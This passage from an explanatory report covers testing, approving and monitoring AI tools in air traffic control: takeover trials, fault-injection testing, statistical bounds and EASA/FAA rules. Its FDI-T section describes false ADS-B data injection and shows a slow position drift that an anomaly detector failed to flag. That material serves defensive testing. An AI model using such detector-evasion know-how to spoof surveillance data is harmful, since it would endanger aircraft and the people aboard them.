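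A provider has to measure that figure in a simulator with its own sectors and controllers. The test should make the AI fail without warning after different periods in charge, in both light and heavy traffic, and record when the controller can correctly state each aircraft's cleared level and the next likely conflict. Time to the first radio call would be misleading, because people can start talking before they understand the situation. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of takeovers finish within the limit, the provider needs 59 independent trials in which every takeover finishes in time. Ten controllers doing six trials each would give 60, but the trials would not be fully independent, since one slow controller could account for several late takeovers.

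The UK review offers some indirect evidence on whether people keep a skill they seldom use. Staff at the Prestwick centre had terminals for entering flight data but made only minor edits, and had no training in entering full plans. NATS told the panel that extra engineers would struggle to maintain their expertise if their main job was to wait for faults. NATS was partly arguing against an expensive proposal, but its claim fits the experience of its own incident teams. They had met the suggested schedule for exercises, yet used the information-sharing software inconsistently on the day, partly because some lacked confidence with it.

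Attending an exercise is therefore weak evidence that a controller is ready. A provider could have controllers work real traffic without the AI at regular intervals, then test them unannounced in the simulator. Comparing a group that practises monthly with one that practises quarterly would show how quickly the skill fades. If takeovers become slower, the AI has to handle less traffic or controllers have to practise more often.

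Controllers also qualify for each position separately. In May 2025 the Philadelphia unit that handles Newark had 22 fully certified controllers and 21 controllers and supervisors in training. Ten of the trainees could work at least one position without an instructor, but only three could work several. If controllers may have to take over from the AI, the roster has to show who on each shift is certified for each position the AI is covering.

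## Testing the whole system and getting it approved

Takeover trials test only one part of the system. A tracker, a speech recogniser and a readback monitor can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined, for example if a false position from the tracker leads the recogniser to the wrong callsign. Developers must therefore test the complete system, and a regulator must decide whether the results justify using it.

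### From recordings to live traffic

A sensible programme starts where mistakes can do no harm and moves towards live traffic in five stages.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic and audio | Errors and false alerts on real speech and tracks | What would have followed from the system's own clearances, because recorded pilots obey the original ones |
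| Injected faults | Whether the system detects known faults, and how quickly | Faults nobody thought of, or how often real ones occur |
| Simulation with controllers | Whether people notice and correct the system's errors | Very rare errors, or how people react when they don't expect a fault |
| Silent running beside live operations | False alerts, delays and feed failures in current traffic | How controllers would respond to the output, which they cannot see |
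| Limited use | Workload and working habits in real service | Rare failures, or performance at other sites |

Replay tests need each sensor's reports as they were before the tracker merged them, and audio with the silences left in. HAAWAII's combined readback monitor, tested with the silences removed, raised 28 alerts per hour of speech. If people were talking 40% of the time, a controller would have received about 11 alerts per hour of elapsed time.

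One way to test the software in simulation with controllers is to give it the same examination as a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses the regulator-certified simulator course that trains and tests new controllers in the UK, with expert instructors judging the AI. This is much closer to real work than a typical research simulation. But a trainee who passes still has to handle live traffic under supervision. Examiners also cannot assume, as they can with a person, that software that copes with one garbled message will cope with a slightly different one.

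The simulator also needs testing. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) presents a simulation for training and evaluating AI controllers, and *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) addresses how to show that such a simulation matches the real airspace. A simulation that accurately reproduces normal climbs and turns may still misrepresent a failing radio or drifting position data.

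Silent running gives a good count of false alerts, but it doesn't reveal the errors that the software misses. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 live readbacks and raises 670 alerts, 180 of them correct. Reviewers then listen to a random 1,000 of the 9,330 readbacks without an alert and find two errors. The best estimate is that the monitor missed about 19 errors across all 9,330, with a 95% range of 2 to 67. Its detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 73% to 99%, and reviewers would have to listen to more readbacks to narrow that range.

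SMART began with limited use around Washington. At the launch, Duffy said "we slow roll this", according to FedScoop, but the system expanded nationwide 50 days later. KUNR reports that Don Beyer, a congressman from northern Virginia, objected to his constituents becoming "guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". Even if none of the 180 flights rerouted by then had a problem, the trial would rule out only problem rates above about 1 in 60.

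### Injecting faults with FDI-T

Real faults are too rare to test every check, so developers put artificial ones into recordings. Cretin, Vernotte and colleagues (2020), in *Test Data Generation for False Data Injection Attack Testing*, describe how the FDI-T framework does this for ADS-B. A test case is

*S* = (*r*, *D*),

where *r* is a recording of genuine traffic and *D* is a list of changes. Each change specifies the affected aircraft, the period and the effect on the data. FDI-T can:

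- replace a value, or add a fixed offset, random noise or a growing drift
- remove some or all of an aircraft's reports
- move an aircraft onto a different path, with speed and direction recalculated to match
- add an aircraft that does not exist
- make one aircraft appear on several paths at once
- insert reports from an earlier flight.

Cretin and colleagues rebuilt a published detector, an autoencoder like the one Ngamboé and colleagues tested, and tried the framework on it. They recreated the five faults the original developers had used. The detector found four (noise, a different route, an altitude drift and a speed drift) but missed the fifth, in which only one message in five arrived. The team suggests that the original recordings may have had longer gaps between messages, which would make the same fault easier to detect.

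They then changed nearly 5,000 messages to make a flight from Oslo to Paris appear up to 100 kilometres off its path over at least 60% of the journey. The detector's score stayed well below the alarm threshold. This is a useful warning that slow changes can go undetected, but the team shows only example flights, gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, and did not test a system in service.

Artificial faults can also differ from what the tester intended. FDI-T's altered path was smoother than real data, so a person could spot it on a graph, and a detector could learn to look for smoothness instead of false positions. The published settings for the noise test add between 0 and 2 to the altitude, but the detector's developers multiplied values by a random number between 0 and 2. At 34,000 feet, adding changes the altitude by at most 2 feet, while multiplying changes it by up to 34,000 feet.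 Developers should compare every altered recording with the original before they interpret the result.

FDI-T changes only ADS-B, and the message format it reads has no field for quality values such as NIC. A test of the whole system also needs radar, flight data and audio synchronized to the same clock. To imitate a GNSS fault, the tester changes the broadcast position but leaves the radar reports and the arrival times used for multilateration unchanged. Changing those too could remove the mismatch that the checks are supposed to detect.

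### A false position and a misheard callsign together

The most valuable tests combine two faults that hide the same danger. In the following test, Norwind 412 is at flight level 340, Norwind 472 is elsewhere in the sector at the same level, and a third flight will cross 412's path at flight level 300.

1. At the start, 412's ADS-B position begins to drift away from the third flight by 20 metres per second. Radar continues to report the true position.
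2. After two minutes, the controller clears 412 to flight level 240. Noise covers part of the callsign, and the recogniser assigns the clearance to 472.
3. The pilot of 412 reads back correctly and descends at 2,000 feet a minute, reaching flight level 300 about two minutes later.

By then the drift has reached 4,800 metres (2.6 NM). If the two aircraft are really 3 NM apart, the display can show 5.6 NM, which looks safe. The system also predicts that 412 will remain at 340, which is a second reason an alert that relies on cleared levels might not go off.

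The tester runs the same traffic with neither fault, with each fault alone and with both, then varies the timing, voices and noise. A further version removes 412 from the callsign list when its position becomes doubtful, to see whether one fault causes the other. *AIRHILT* uses fixed random seeds so that developers can repeat a scenario with exactly the same variations. The test should record four measures:

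- **Time to detection.** For each fault, this is the time from its start to the first correct warning. Runs without a warning count as undetected and must not disappear from the average. AIRHILT starts its clock when the conflict begins, which is useful but does not show how long the underlying fault went unnoticed.
- **Wrong clearances accepted.** This is the number of clearances and readbacks that the system records with a wrong callsign or value without asking anyone, divided by the number it processed.
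- **Alerts per hour.** The tester counts correct and false alerts separately, and includes the runs without faults.
- **Smallest separation.** The tester calculates this from true positions. At each moment, divide the horizontal distance by 5 NM and the vertical distance by 1,000 feet, and keep the larger result. The lowest value in the run is the score, and anything below 1 means lost separation. At 3 NM and 400 feet, the score is 0.6.

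Suppose the system misses 10% of position faults and 5% of callsign faults when each occurs alone. If the misses are independent, it should miss both faults in about 2 of 400 runs that combine them. Missing both in 10 runs would be strong evidence of a common cause.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

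(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 3,000 exchanges and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. A single failure in the 3,000 raises the bound to 4.7/*n*, or about 1 in 630. If developers then fix the software, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different version. AIRHILT ran each conflict type ten times, so even if all ten runs had gone perfectly, the bound for that type would be 26%.

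The same calculation shows how long the safety targets per flight hour would take to test in a sector that always contains 15 aircraft.

| Target | Flight hours without a failure | Time in one sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.3 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 23 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 23,000 years |

Watching traffic cannot show that a system meets the strictest targets, so the provider has to measure the failure rate of each safeguard separately, then show how far the safeguards fail independently of each other.

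### Correlated traffic and misleading averages

The bound also assumes that every trial is independent, which consecutive radio exchanges are not. They share a controller, a radio, the weather and many of the same flights. If *n* exchanges come from sessions of *m* exchanges each, and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a session, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

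For 3,000 exchanges from 30 sessions of 100, the result depends heavily on *ρ*.

| Correlation *ρ* | Effective trials | 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 504 | 1 in 168 |
| 0.2 | 144 | 1 in 48 |
| 1 | 30 | 1 in 10 |

The formula is only approximate when failures are rare, and *ρ* cannot be estimated from a test with no failures. A cautious developer would therefore count sessions as well as exchanges, and prefer recording 300 short sessions to 30 long ones.

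An average error rate can hide a group for which the system works badly. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 exchanges involve an accent that was rare in training, and the system gets 8% of them wrong but only 0.1% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.5%, which describes neither group. The same can happen with one speaker, one airport or one type of fault, so testers need to split the results by accent, speaker, airport and fault type.

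Testing every combination of accent, airport and fault is impractical. Five accents, four airports and six types of fault make 120 combinations, which would require 360,000 exchanges at 3,000 each. Developers can test each category separately and test only the combinations that the hazard assessment identifies as dangerous. With so many groups, a few will look bad by chance, so developers need to repeat any test that gives a poor result, using new recordings.

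### What regulators ask for

An EASA paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) lists questions that a regulator could ask an applicant. The table pairs four of the paper's subjects with evidence that the developer of an air traffic control AI could provide.

| Subject | What EASA asks | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | How the developer selected, labelled and protected the data, and whether it is representative | Hours of speech by accent, airport and radio, with the error rate of the transcripts |
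| Operating limits | Where the system may operate and what nobody should use it for | Named sectors, a minimum audio quality and required radar coverage |
| Robustness | How the system performs in normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions | Fault injection results, split by type of fault |
| Monitoring | How the operator will detect falling performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and misuse | Regular audits, with limits at which the operator withdraws the system |

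EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The applicant has to show that the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong, which takeover trials measure.

The requirements depend on the system's AI level, as defined by EASA. Level 0 software analyses information without a link to decisions. Level 1 software helps a person take in information or decide, which fits SMART and readback alerts. Level 2 software takes decisions or actions under human oversight. This level would probably include automatic display entries and clearances that software issues while a controller supervises. At Level 3, people have little or no real-time role.

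### Where the rules stand in late 2026

| Document | Status | AI roles covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Published November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses pending in September | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance published in March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds Level 3 |
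| EUROCAE and SAE standard, ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft opened for consultation in 2025; apparently not final | Development of safety-related products in any role |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024 | A plan for developing approval methods, without a route for each role |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; high-risk duties still to apply | Safety components, through aviation rules |

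NPA 2025-07 contains general standards. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build these standards into the rules for each area of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described that proposal as still to come in September. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations it may change, including those on air traffic services, controller licensing and ground equipment.

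Issue 03 matters for the separation policies described earlier because it adds reinforcement learning to EASA's guidance. It also covers operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It is still a proposal, and even the final version will only be guidance.

EUROCAE and SAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly developing ED-324/ARP6983. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators are likely to accept it as a way of showing compliance. The standard describes development as a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, developers design and validate the model. In the second, they implement it and verify it on the hardware that will run it. Verifying it on that hardware matters because a model compressed to run faster can give different answers from the one that passed the tests. *Towards On-Board Implementation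 of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (August 2026) still cites the consultation version of ED-324.

In April 2024, while the FAA was preparing its roadmap, FedScoop's *In deploying AI, the Federal Aviation Administration faces unique challenges* described the agency's approach as cautious. The published roadmap distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use, and recommends starting with low-risk applications. It does not specify tests for a supplier to pass, and the FAA does not seem to have issued a binding standard for AI in air traffic control since.

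The EU AI Act applies to air traffic management indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. Lawmakers must now take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved later start dates for high-risk systems. *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) gives these as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components under EU product laws. The date the aviation rules themselves change matters more for air traffic control, and it has not yet been set.

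The regulations that EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) covers already require certification or a declaration of compliance for air traffic equipment, and approval for its designers and manufacturers. However, there is no agreed way yet to show that a learned component meets those rules.

### Could a regulator approve learned software to issue clearances?

Doubters point to traceability. In conventional safety software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but EASA acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) argues that lack of transparency limits the use of reinforcement learning in air traffic control. In the United States, the people promoting AI also rule out this role for now. Buckendorf says of SMART that "the machine never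 makes a decision", and Duffy says a human will always manage the airspace.

Others think behaviour can supply much of the evidence. Nobody can trace a human controller's decisions to requirements either, and regulators license controllers based on training, examinations and supervised work. Carvell and colleagues apply the examination part to AI. EASA's interest in Level 3 also shows that it does not rule out advanced automation in principle. Its slides published by ICAO list conflict detection and resolution among possible uses of AI in air traffic management.

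Both arguments have gaps. Traceable code can fail badly, as NATS's flight plan software did, though engineers could find the missing logic and add it. Retraining a neural network to fix one case may break others. An examination covers perhaps a few hundred situations, which by the 3/*n* bound proves little about rare failures. Explanations don't solve the problem of corrupted input either. A system can accurately explain that it cleared a flight to descend because its data showed the nearest traffic 6 NM away, when the traffic was really 3 NM away.

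A compromise is to let the learned component propose each clearance and have simple conventional software check it against the tracks and levels. Regulators could then concentrate on the checker, which engineers can analyse fully. But a checker that uses the same false position or misheard callsign will approve the same wrong clearance, so it needs its own sensor data and confirmed flight data. Even then, it may reject an unsafe clearance but be unable to supply a safe one in time. On present evidence, regulators have a much stronger case for approving software that suggests clearances to a controller than software that transmits them itself.

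### What to watch after deployment

Approval applies to the system and conditions that the developer tested, and both will change. Airlines launch with new callsigns, airports renumber runways as magnetic north shifts, and new procedures bring new phrases and waypoints. The provider usually knows about these changes in advance, so it can add the new words, test them with several voices and watch the first weeks of use closely.

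Radio changes are easier to overlook because a new headset, receiver or digital voice link can alter the sound without making it worse for people. The provider should record the old and new equipment in parallel, run both recordings through the recogniser and compare the errors. If it compares only confidence scores, it may miss new errors that the recogniser makes with high confidence.

Daily correction rates can reveal unexpected changes. Suppose controllers normally correct 3% of 1,000 commands a day, or 30, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 from chance alone. More than 46 corrections in a day, about three standard deviations above normal, would justify an investigation. But if a new airline accounts for 20 of those commands and the software gets half of them wrong, the expected total rises only to 39, which is below that threshold. The provider therefore has to track new callsigns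 separately. It also has to audit a random sample of entries, since the correction rate can fall simply because controllers have stopped checking.

Retraining needs care because a model can improve on average and still make new mistakes. If accuracy on 10,000 test commands rises from 94% to 95%, the new model may have fixed 300 errors and introduced 200. Reviewers should examine the consequences of those 200 errors, then repeat the fault tests and run the model silently before it replaces the old one. They should also check the training data for errors that controllers accepted without correcting, which happened often in the Vienna simulation. If developers treat every accepted entry as correct, the next model will learn from those errors.

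Finally, the provider has to measure the share of correct alerts that controllers act on in time. False alerts are left out because ignoring them does no harm. EASA warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and published field data on ignored readback alerts seems scarce. If a monitor detects 90% of errors and controllers act on 90% of its correct alerts, together they catch 81% of errors. If controllers later act on only 60%, this falls to 54%, even though the software performs as before. A louder alarm might restore some attention for a while, but if most alerts are false, the provider should reduce those first.
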